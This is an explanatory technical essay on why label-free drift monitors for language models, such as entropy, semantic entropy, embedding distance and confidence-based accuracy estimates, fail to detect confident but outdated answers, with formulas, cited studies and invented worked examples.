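# Why drift monitors miss a language model's confident but outdated answers

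## What is a stale answer, and what do label-free monitors watch?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token from a probability distribution over the possible next ones. Training on a large body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. The latest date represented in that text is the model's training cutoff. The weights then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, but facts keep changing, so some answers that were right when training ended become wrong while people are still using the model. Companies that run these models track them with automatic monitors, many of which have no access to correct answers and can easily miss an outdated answer.

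In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models about office-holders, coaches, chairs and owners. One of these models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, has a training cutoff of September 2022. It gave a stale answer when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, naming Wolf. Tom Wolf was governor at the cutoff, but Josh Shapiro took over in January 2023.

### Stale answers and other wrong answers

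A stale answer is one that was correct at some earlier time but is no longer correct when the model gives it. Identifying one requires knowing the fact's history, so nobody can do it by reading the answer alone. Elbadry and colleagues matched each output against a dated list of people who had held the post, taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They counted an output that matched nobody on the list as a confabulation, an invented answer that was never correct. Llama-2 confabulated when it named Bilić as the 2026 coach of the football club NK Lokomotiva. On questions whose answer had changed since the cutoff, this model confabulated more often than it gave stale answers, with 864 outputs naming someone who had never held the post and 355 naming a former holder.

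Some answers were always wrong because the model learned a common misconception from its training text. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish these from confabulations, which are arbitrary, meaning that the answer varies with irrelevant details such as the random seed. By that test, a stale answer looks more like a learned misconception, since both come from training text and both can be the same every time. But the stale answer used to be right, so a test on the day of the model's release could have marked it correct.

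That last point holds only if the fact changed after release, and often it changed earlier. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected medical questions from Cochrane reviews, which summarise clinical evidence and are often updated. The verdict had changed on 512 of the 1,535 questions with more than one review. For instance, a 2014 review strongly supported giving probiotics to preterm infants to prevent a severe bowel disease, while the 2023 update called for further large trials. Mistral 24B's answer still endorsed the treatment and cited the 2014 review.

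Most of the newer verdicts in that dataset predate the models' cutoffs, so the models probably had the newer text available and reproduced the older view anyway. Such an answer is already stale at launch, so a monitor that compares today with launch day has no change to find. The eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32 to 41 percent of the 512 questions, but some of those matches must be luck because the models had only three verdicts to choose from, which makes the size of the effect harder to determine.

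### Why operators monitor without labels

A label is the correct answer to a logged question, established independently of the model. Labels are expensive. Vladika and colleagues needed a physician and a biomedical engineer to check all 512 changed verdicts by hand, and a busy assistant may receive more questions than that in a minute. The usual substitute is a second language model that grades the first model's answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) point out in *Entropy Sentinel* that the cost of such a judge grows with traffic, so operators grade only a small portion of the answers. A judge also has its own training cutoff. Unless it can look things up, a judge from the same period as Llama-2 may well mark "Wolf" as correct.

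The correct answer can also take years to establish. A 2011 Cochrane review on long-term antibiotics for children with recurrent urinary infections concluded that larger trials were needed. The 2019 review concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, perhaps only a little. Anyone who wanted to grade a confident "yes" in 2012 would have had to wait until 2019 for that conclusion.

Label-free monitors are appealing because they use only questions, answers and the model's own scores or internal states. Their signals fall into four families.

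### What appears on the dashboard

Confidence scores are the cheapest, because the model computes the underlying probabilities anyway. The simplest score is the token probability, the share of probability that the model gave to the token it produced. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. H is about 0.15 (using natural logarithms) when one candidate has probability 0.97 and two others have 0.02 and 0.01, and it is 1.39 when four candidates have 0.25 each. Low entropy means the model is confident. Commercial interfaces return at most the 20 most likely candidates, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro sum over those and ignore the rest. A dashboard would typically plot the average entropy per day or per topic.

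Token entropy also rises when the model wavers between two phrasings of the same answer. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, gets around this. The monitor asks the same question ten times, puts two answers in one cluster if each implies the other, and computes the entropy over clusters. In the version that uses only the text of the answers, with n_c of the N samples in cluster c, the formula is:

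SE = −Σ (n_c/N) log(n_c/N)

Suppose all ten samples name Wolf, some as "Tom Wolf" and some as "Governor Wolf". They form one cluster, so the semantic entropy is 0. If the samples split 4, 3, 2 and 1 among four different names, the entropy is 1.28. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* already recommends semantic entropy as a "safety gate in clinical workflows" and treats agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy. But ten samples that all name Shapiro also score 0, because semantic entropy measures only agreement between samples, not whether their answer is current.

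An operator with access to the model's internals can also use a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of an answer from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to the answer.

Embedding drift monitors track the traffic as a whole. An embedding is a vector that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. The monitor computes a distance between the vectors from a reference window, such as the questions from the month after launch, and those from a current window. One common choice, maximum mean discrepancy, adds up the average similarity inside each window and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. It stays near zero when both windows come from the same distribution. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*,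 turn such a distance into an alarm. They cut both windows into batches, measure how far each batch lies from a matching batch of training data, and run a paired t-test on the differences. The dashboard shows the distance or the p-value, and the alarm goes off when p drops below a threshold such as 0.05. Their tests used simulated numerical data, but an operator can apply the same procedure to embeddings of questions or answers.

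Output statistics are cruder. They include average answer length, the share of questions the model refuses, and the share of traffic on each topic. A change in these statistics can look like good news even when many answers are flawed. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded four AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, against 3 percent in an earlier BBC round. Yet 45 percent of the answers to the core questions had at least one significant problem, and outdated information was among the most common accuracy errors. In late May 2025, about five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave an answer naming him as the current pope.

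The most ambitious signal is an estimate of accuracy itself. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro summarise the entropy of each answer in a handful of statistics, feed these to a small classifier that outputs a probability P̂(x) that answer x is correct, and average over a topic or a day:

Â = (1/n) Σ P̂(x)

The classifier needs labels only when the operator builds it. After training on two sets of science and mathematics problems, it estimated the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini on eight unseen sets with an average error of 3 percentage points. For GPT-OSS 20B, the error was 15 points. However, the correct answer to a school mathematics problem does not change over time, so the experiment does not show whether the estimate stays accurate when answers go stale.

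### Input shift and concept shift

Write X for a question and Y for its correct answer. The stream of questions and correct answers then has a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

Input shift is a change in P(X), the mix of questions, while the correct answer to each question stays the same. This happens, for example, when an election year brings more questions about governors. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability that an answer is correct for a given question, and P(X) may stay the same. When Shapiro took office, the probability that "Wolf" is the correct answer to "Who governs Pennsylvania?" went from 1 to 0. The notation applies here to undated questions, because the answer to a dated question such as "Who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2022?" doesn't change.

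*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) reports that a change in P(Y|X) is called real drift or concept drift, and a change in P(X) is called virtual drift or data drift. But "concept drift" can also mean any change in the joint distribution. Tan and colleagues use this broader meaning for their concept drift detector, which tests whether P(X) has changed. They state that without labels one can detect a change in P(X), alone or in combination with a change in P(Y|X), but not a change in P(Y|X) alone. A buyer who sees "concept drift detection" on a product page could easily miss this limit. It matters most where someone has approved a system based on tests at release, because later changes in the environment undermine the assumption that the tested performance still holds (Zhou, 2026, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*).

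Concept shift affects some kinds of question more often than others. The change rate of a kind of question is the probability per unit of time that its correct answer changes. It is high for football coaches and practically zero for birthplaces. Change rates can be combined with the current mix of questions and the time since the training cutoff to give the expected stale share, the estimated fraction of current questions whose correct answer has changed since the cutoff. If a tenth of all questions concern football coaches and the correct answer to half of those has changed, they add 5 percentage points to the expected stale share. This is a forecast about the questions, and the model may still answer some of the changed ones correctly, for example when it can search the web.

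### Calibration and AUROC

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 90 are correct, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers. If 15 of the 90 then expire and the model's confidence stays at 0.9, an accuracy estimate based on confidence is still 90 percent, but true accuracy has dropped to 75 percent. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro make calibration an explicit condition of their method, and expiring answers can violate that condition after the operator has checked it.

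AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two stale answers have entropies of 0.2 and 1.5 and two correct answers have 0.1 and 0.9. The stale answer has the higher entropy in three of the four stale-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank positive cases below negative ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports values below 0.5 for three of six error detectors on very small models, including one that used a language model as judge.

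An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which cases count as positive. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, against 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings, but they count every kind of wrong answer as positive. A score could reach 0.79 by detecting confabulations and still be useless on stale answers. A score can also be well calibrated but rank answers poorly. For example, a score that assigns every answer the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated on average but has an AUROC of 0.5.

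### The log claim and the confidence claim

People who argue that drift monitors miss stale answers tend to run together two claims that need different evidence.

The log claim is that nothing in the record of questions, answers and scores changes on the day the fact changes. It compares the same system before and after the event. The claim is very nearly true by definition if the weights are fixed, the mix of questions stays the same and no new text comes in from outside, so the interesting cases are mostly those where one of these conditions fails.

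The confidence claim is that a model's confidence does not separate stale answers from correct ones given at the same moment. Only measurement can settle this. Elbadry and colleagues call methods that rely on uncertainty or correctness signals "structurally blind to drift", but in their own data, one class of stale answers has higher mean entropy than correct answers.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a club replaces its coach every year. The training text names several coaches, so the model spreads its probability over them, and entropy is high both before and after the latest dismissal. Entropy doesn't change on the day of the dismissal, but its high level does mark the question as risky. Or suppose a governor resigns and thousands of people ask who the new one is. The mix of topics in users' questions changes sharply within hours, but the model may name the old governor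 with the same entropy as it names any governor still in office.

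## Can any monitor without labels see that the truth has changed?

A monitor without labels can't detect that the truth has changed if the change doesn't affect anything the model receives. This follows from the log claim. The claim's conditions deserve more attention than its short proof, because real deployments often don't meet them, sometimes in ways that help the operator.

### The argument, step by step

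Start with a single question, X. The model computes a probability distribution over tokens and draws from it using random numbers, U. With fixed weights, the answer depends on X and U and on nothing else:

A = f(X, U)

The same holds for the token probabilities, the entropy and the embeddings. It also holds for the model's internal activations, so a probe doesn't escape the argument. A week's log L is therefore a function of that week's questions and random numbers:

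L = h(X₁, U₁, …, Xₙ, Uₙ)

The correct answer Y doesn't appear in this formula. In a pure concept shift, only P(Y|X) changes, and the random numbers still come from the same generator, so L has the same distribution before and after the change. The entries differ from week to week because the questions differ, but the week of the change is no more likely to look unusual than any other. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*. Under their definition of concept shift with unchanged inputs, the probability distribution is the same before and after the change if the labels are ignored.

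An alarm computes some statistic T from the log and fires when T exceeds a threshold c. Since T is a function of L, its distribution doesn't change either:

P(T > c after the change) = P(T > c before the change) = α

Here α is the false-alarm rate. If α is 5 percent per week and the weeks are independent, the alarm has about a 40 percent chance of firing at least once in any ten weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), whether or not a rule changed just before them. An operator who remembers an alarm going off soon after a rule changed may be remembering a coincidence.

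A more sophisticated T doesn't help, whether it is a neural network trained on years of logs or a running total that accumulates weak evidence over months. Adding grades from a second language model doesn't help either if that model's weights also stay fixed and it looks nothing up, because its grades then depend only on the logged text and its own random numbers.

### An invented example: the medicines assistant

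Suppose an assistant answers the same 1,000 questions about medicines every week, always gives the same answers, and gets 80 wrong. A regulator then lowers the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. Forty answers that used to be right now give the wrong limit, so true accuracy falls from 92 to 88 percent.

| Invented figures | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 1,000 | 920 | 880 |
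| Mean token entropy | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Embedding distance from the launch month | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | 92% | 92% |

Splitting the dashboard by topic doesn't help. Suppose 50 of the questions concern this painkiller, and the number answered correctly has fallen from 46 (92 percent) to 6 (12 percent). The entropy curve for that topic is still flat.

The last row of the table may seem surprising, since an accuracy estimate is supposed to warn of exactly this. Average thresholded confidence, a method that Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, is simple enough to follow by hand. At launch, pharmacists grade 1,000 answers and find 920 correct. The operator sorts these answers by confidence and places a threshold t so that 920 of them lie above it. Suppose t comes out at 0.71. From then on the operator needs no labels, because the estimated accuracy for any week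 is the share of answers above the threshold:

Â = (number of answers with confidence above t) / n

In the week after the dose limit changes, 920 of the 1,000 answers still have a confidence above 0.71, so the estimate is still 92 percent. The 40 newly wrong answers have the same confidence they had when they were right, so the count stays the same wherever they are in the ranking. If all 40 had a confidence of 0.60, for example, they would be below the threshold in both weeks. With fresh questions every week, the count would typically vary by about 9 answers around 920, both before and after the change.

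Other estimators of this type have the same weakness. Confidence-based performance estimation, a method in the open-source monitoring tool NannyML, calculates a classifier's expected accuracy from its predicted probabilities. Like the estimator of Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, it depends on calibration. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that its estimate is typically too high under concept drift. For the medicines assistant, the estimate would be 4 points too high and would stay there until someone graded enough answers against the new limit to notice.

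### When the questions move a little

In practice the mix of questions always shifts somewhat, and the exact equality then becomes an upper limit. Sanderink (2026) derives this limit for models that rank stocks in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*. A second model predicts how wrong each stock's ranking is likely to be, and an investor would like to average those predictions into a daily warning that the ranking has stopped working. The same mathematics applies to any score that depends only on inputs.

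It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event E:

d(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Let δ be the distance between the distribution of a whole week's questions before the change and the distribution after it. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often a detector stays silent when nothing has changed, and how often it fires when something has. For the best possible detector that uses only scores,

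balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + d(scores before, scores after)) ≤ ½ (1 + δ)

The equality is Le Cam's lemma, a classical result. The best detector fires on exactly the score patterns that are more probable after the change than before, and its advantage over guessing is half the distance. The inequality holds because the scores are computed from the questions. Any event defined by the scores is also an event defined by the questions, so the largest difference in probability between the two periods can't be greater for score events than for question events. A language model's sampling noise doesn't raise the limit, since it has the same distribution in both periods.

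For an alarm with false-alarm rate α and detection rate β, the formula reduces to

β ≤ α + δ

If δ is 0.10 and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, the alarm detects the change at most 15 percent of the time. If δ is 0, the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate, and the AUROC of any such score is exactly 0.5, however large the log is. Sanderink doesn't claim the δ = 0 case is new, since research on data streams had long distinguished changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y|X).

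δ describes the week as a whole, so small changes can add up. Suppose painkiller questions rise from 50 to 60 per 1,000. That changes the distribution of a single question by only 0.01, but an alarm on the weekly count with a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent would fire roughly 40 percent of the time. If they rise only to 52, it would fire about 9 percent of the time. Constant topic shares aren't enough for strict undetectability, because the order of the questions also matters. If the usual 50 painkiller questions all arrive on Tuesday morning instead of spreading over the week, a monitor that tracks bunching could detect the change even though every topic keeps its share of the traffic.

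### What the experiments can and cannot show

An experiment would add little support to the argument, because its outcome is certain in advance, but it can show how well the same monitors work when inputs do change. Sanderink used an image classifier with 93.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One test corrupted the 10,000 test images in 95 different ways and measured how well monitors could use the classifier's scores to identify batches with low accuracy. Average thresholded confidence, plain average confidence, entropy and the disagreement between two models all reached an AUROC of 0.998 or 0.999. Average thresholded confidence also estimated the accuracy fairly well, with a mean error of 6 percentage points, compared with 23 for plain average confidence.

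The other test left the images unchanged and shuffled the labels in 95 random ways. The classifier's average loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.26 depending on the shuffle, but every label-free score had an AUROC of 0.500. Only a measure that used the labels still worked. The monitors that failed had been almost perfect on corrupted images, so good performance on input shift is no reason to trust them to detect expired facts.

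*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) follows common advice in listing disagreement between models among the signals that can reveal concept drift. Disagreement can't reveal it when the two models are fixed and the questions are unchanged, because whether the models disagree then depends only on the question and the sampling noise. Disagreement can become informative if the operator adds a model trained after the fact changed, but the information then comes from the newer training text, which amounts to an outside source. The same paper describes detectors that aim to flag only harmful shifts by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. The bound also applies to these detectors, as long as the error predictor stays fixed.

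Solozobov also ran a larger test on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. A simple model trained on loans from 2008 predicted defaults for each year from 2009 to 2018, and four label-free monitors compared each year with 2008. Two of them used the population stability index, a common measure in banking. It sorts values into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of loans in bin i in the reference year and qᵢ the share in the current year. One index tracked the borrowers' features and the other tracked the model's predicted scores. The remaining monitors tracked the entropy and the distribution of the model's confidence.

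To simulate a pure concept shift, Solozobov flipped the recorded outcome of 3 percent of the loans in 2009, rising to 25 percent from 2013 on, and left the features unchanged. None of the monitors moved at all in any year. No other result was possible, because the monitors never use the outcomes. Solozobov therefore calls the test a structural verification, which confirms that no labels leaked into the monitors. The companion study on about 590,000 card transactions had the same result.

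In another comparison in the loan study, Solozobov added random noise to three features, including income, in two copies of the data, and also flipped up to 20 percent of the outcomes in one copy. The monitors gave identical readings for both. In 2013, for example, the feature index was 1.944 with and without the flipped outcomes. The noise changed the readings, but an operator could not have told from them whether the outcomes had changed too. The noise also lowered the entropy that year, from 0.765 to 0.736, so an operator watching only entropy would have concluded that the model had become slightly more certain.

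Even with no injected fault, the combined alert stood at "critical" in every year from 2011, because borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade. Using a single reference year for a whole decade is a stress test, and periodic retraining would have kept the alerts lower. Still, an alert that is already at its maximum can't rise when something else goes wrong. Solozobov could isolate the effect of the noise by subtracting the readings for the same year without noise, but an operator has no noise-free version of the live data to compare against.

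Detectors from the research literature don't avoid the problem. In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (2024), Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues found 61 publications on the subject, selected ten algorithms that they could implement reliably, and tested seven of them on eleven real data streams. They acknowledge the same limit as Tan and colleagues. The benchmark didn't need to measure this limit, because it follows from the detectors receiving only the inputs.

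For example, the Discriminative Drift Detector, one of the three detectors they recommend, trains a classifier to tell older data from recent data and raises an alarm if the classifier does well enough. For the medicines assistant, the older and recent questions come from the same distribution, so the classifier can't do better than chance.

### "Conformal blindness" is a different result

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes monitors that use labels and still miss an enormous shift. This is a different argument from the one above, though the title makes the two easy to confuse. The monitors build on conformal prediction, a method that outputs a range or set of plausible answers and guarantees that it contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. The guarantee requires that the order of the examples carries no information.

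To test that requirement, the monitor waits for each correct answer to arrive, computes a conformity score that measures how typical the example is, and ranks this score among the earlier ones. The ranks, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, should be evenly spread. The monitor bets imaginary money that they aren't, and if its capital grows large, something has changed.

In Hallberg Szabadváry's example, two correlated quantities, X and Y, both average 0, and the best prediction of Y is half of X. The averages then jump to 20 for X and 10 for Y. The new data lie far from the old, but half of X is still the best prediction of Y. The conformity score depends only on how likely Y is given X, so its distribution stays the same and the monitor's capital never grows. If both averages instead jump only to 2, the relation between X and Y changes, and the capital rises above 10²⁵⁵.

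The missed shift is harmless because P(X) changed but P(Y|X) didn't, so the predictions remain valid and the ranges don't widen. A stale answer is the opposite case, since the questions stay the same while the correct answer changes. An ordinary input monitor would catch the jump to 20 and 10 at once, and a monitor with fresh labels could catch stale answers.

The sequel, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), is closer to the case of monitoring confidence. It proves that, for independent examples, no monitor of this kind can detect a shift that preserves the distribution of the score it uses. In the demonstration, the score was the classifier's highest class probability, which needs no labels. The classifier was trained on handwritten digits and was 92.6 percent accurate. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit in the test stream with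 a handwritten letter, picked at random from the five letters closest to it in confidence. The monitor raised no alarm, although every image was now a letter, which a digit classifier cannot identify. When the letters were not matched for confidence, the monitor quickly raised an alarm.

In terms of the bound, the distance between the scores was close to 0 while δ was close to 1. The images contained the information, but reducing each image to a single number discarded it. The operator could therefore fix this by choosing another score or by comparing the images themselves. With a pure concept shift, δ itself is 0, so no choice of score can help.

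### Which conditions fail in practice

Real traffic changes all the time with the seasons, marketing and user growth, but the argument doesn't require the mix of questions to stay the same. It only requires that the change in the fact doesn't influence the questions. Compare two possible worlds on the same date, one in which the dose limit has changed and one in which it hasn't. If the questions have the same distribution in both worlds, the log contains no evidence about which world it came from, however much the traffic has drifted since launch. This also applies to assistants whose instructions include the current date, because the date is the same in both worlds. The date can still help someone forecast how many facts have probably expired, which is a different task from detecting that one has.

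Widely reported changes often affect what users ask. If the evening news covers the new dose limit, painkiller questions might jump from 50 to 300 a week, and a topic monitor would fire. The same jump could follow a shortage or a celebrity's overdose while the old limit is still correct, so the alarm indicates interest in the topic, not an error in the answers. Someone who reads the flagged questions may learn about the change, because some users will mention the new limit. Souza and colleagues find no reason to believe an earlier claim that P(X) and P(Y|X) rarely change together.

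Sanderink's stock data contain a possible case. Over 1,865 trading days, the average predicted error was hardly better than chance at identifying days when the ranking failed (AUROC 0.55). From January to May 2024, when the inputs were also shifting, its AUROC was 0.75. That window has only 84 days, and the data cover at most 100 hand-picked AI-related stocks, so this is weak evidence that input shifts help by a predictable amount.

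The hint from the news is also temporary. Interest fades after a few weeks and the mix of questions returns to normal, but the model keeps quoting the old limit. With some detectors, the alarm can stop even if the extra interest lasts, because their reference window slides forward with the stream and soon consists of post-change traffic. Lukats and colleagues distinguish these from detectors with a fixed reference window.

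An unpublicized change gives a monitor without labels no hint. A regulator may revise a leaflet without press coverage, and patients who haven't heard about the revision ask the same questions as before. Fraud is a harder case because someone may deliberately keep the inputs unchanged. Solozobov notes that fraudsters adapt their methods while preserving the statistical profile of legitimate transactions.

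Users' follow-up messages can also provide evidence that the truth has changed. A user who knows the new limit may object that the pharmacist said something different. This objection becomes part of the next input, so the distribution of whole conversations can change even if the opening questions don't. How much this helps depends on how many users know the correct answer, and those who do have less reason to ask. Suppose the medicines assistant normally receives 20 objections a week, and 2 of the 40 people with a newly wrong answer object. The count rises from 20 to 22, well within the usual variation of about 4 or 5.

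Retrieval, where the assistant fetches documents before it answers, breaks the assumption more directly. When the regulator's new leaflet is added to the document collection, the model receives different text for the same question, and both its answer and its confidence can change. If the collection still holds the old leaflet, the original argument applies again, with the documents as part of the input.

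A model update breaks the assumption of fixed weights. It changes the function f, and with it the entropy, the answer embeddings and the refusal rate, whether or not any fact has changed. If a provider replaces the model without notice in the same week that the dose limit changes, the monitors may well fire. But they would also have fired if the limit had stayed the same, and the new model may still give the old limit.

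## Why does a model stay confident in an answer that has expired?

A model's confidence measures how concentrated its learned distribution over answers is. It isn't a judgement about whether the answer holds today. The simplest case is a sentence that the training text completes in only two ways. Suppose a share q of the passages name Wolf as governor and the rest name someone else, and the model gives Wolf probability p. For each passage, pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the name that actually came next. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

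loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = q, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability for an answer equals the share of passages that give that answer. If 97 of 100 passages name Wolf, a well-trained model gives him a probability of about 0.97. The passages don't change when Wolf leaves office, so the model still gives him about 0.97.

### When pretraining makes confidence match accuracy

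Users mostly ask questions in wordings that never occurred in the training text, so counting passages can't be the whole explanation. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a theory of why a model that only learned to predict the next token can still have sensible confidence in whole answers. They sample 50 answers to a question and group them by meaning. The share of the largest group is the model's semantic confidence, c. Let y be 1 if the largest group's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model is semantically calibrated if

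E[y − c | c] = 0

where the average runs over a distribution D of questions and their correct answers.

If the model is right on only 60 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent, it could lower its loss by taking some probability away from its top answer on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on D exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss on D. They assume that pretraining has already made every such adjustment that is easy to learn, which is plausible but only partly proven. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. For example, a model can't make "Paris" answers less likely overall if nothing in its early computation indicates how likely it is to answer "Paris".

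The evidence for the theory is fairly strong. In more than 650 experiments on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, nearly all base models (models that have only been pretrained) were well calibrated when they answered directly. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated.

However, both the definition and the proof refer to D. Pretraining lowers the loss on text that already exists, so it can't reward an adjustment that would pay off only after a future change of governor. Suppose a share s of the correct answers at confidence level c later expire. Ignoring the rare wrong answers that come true, accuracy at that level becomes

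c × (1 − s)

If a calibrated model's answers expire at the same rate at every confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy is largest where the model is most confident. When 20 percent have expired, answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 76 percent of the time, a gap of 19 points, and answers with a confidence of 0.40 are right 32 percent of the time, a gap of 8 points. This follows from the definition of calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test their models on expired facts.

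Their theory also includes a check that needs no labels. They train a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone, and they expect the model to be well calibrated if the add-on succeeds. On grade-school math problems, calibration error tended to be low where the add-on predicted well. But the log claim applies to this check too, so its result would have been the same before and after Shapiro took office.

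### What later training does to confidence

Most assistants are trained further after pretraining. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration from methods that maximise a reward or fit human preferences instead of minimising cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version tuned on example answers were reasonably well calibrated, but a version tuned on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much worse. Across all their tuned models, the typical error was overconfidence.

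Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident, not overconfident as one might expect. On the grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of tuning on six open models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. The average gap was 15.8 percentage points larger for tuned models in their usual chat format than for the base models. The chat format accounted for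 less than 3 of those points. The gap rose from 6 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6 to 42 for Gemma 3 4B.

The same study found that models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own, an effect it calls "ownership bias". The researchers showed each model a question with an answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true", and 27 points when the model chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". A monitor that asks an assistant to rate the reply it has just given would get the inflated rating, but presenting the reply as the user's reduces the inflation.

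None of these questions tested stale facts, and overconfidence alone wouldn't stop a monitor from ranking answers. If tuning added the same amount to every confidence score, the AUROC wouldn't change. It would be worse if tuning removed the runner-up answers. One explanation that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite from earlier work is that preference tuning concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of alternatives that may be correct. For a fact that has changed before, those alternatives may be the only sign in the model's output that the answer can change.

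### Why asking ten times doesn't help

Resampling can't test whether a confident answer is still correct, because every sample comes from the same distribution. If the model gives the old answer with probability 0.97, ten independent samples all agree 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), and the semantic entropy is then exactly zero. Taking a hundred samples would estimate the 0.97 more precisely but add no information about who is governor now.

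*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets, when all of a model's sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero in every such case, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and its AUROC on these questions is necessarily 0.5.

Their alternative uses logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so two candidates with scores of 12 and 8 get the same probabilities (0.98 and 0.02) as two with scores of 4 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that the discarded magnitude reflects how well training covered the topic, so they average the scores of the tokens in the answer and treat low values as a warning. On the unanimous answers, this raised the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.67, depending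 on the model and dataset. The method may do worse on stale answers, because a long-serving governor gets plenty of coverage and the raw scores for his name may well be high.

Common misconceptions are a closer comparison. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a popular belief. With five samples per question, mean entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, with standard deviations of 0.089 and 0.142. The wrong answers were somewhat less consistent on average, but the two groups overlapped heavily, and entropy separated them with an AUROC of only 0.58.

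Confidence can still help detect other kinds of errors. Cho and colleagues also asked Qwen2-7B whether a given answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as a score. Its AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.95 on three ordinary question sets but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. The failure is specific to errors that the training text supports, which include stale answers. A stale answer should in one respect be harder to detect than a popular myth, because the training text often includes material that debunks the myth but nothing that contradicts an answer that expired after the cutoff.

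Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models make confident errors even on questions they can answer correctly. They picked questions that a model consistently answered correctly, asked them again within one of two fixed prompts, such as a request for help in a child's voice, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. In 10 to 40 percent of these errors, the model's confidence was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. They deliberately excluded errors where the model had learned the wrong answer, which leaves out most outdated answers, except perhaps those from models that have learned the newer fact but tend to give the older one.

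### Facts that have changed before

In the cases so far, nearly all the training text gave the same answer. But many facts that expire after the cutoff also changed several times before it, so the text contains competing answers. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, call the result averaging. For example, some articles say LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and others say he plays for the Lakers. A model trained on both without dates may end up with low confidence in either team.

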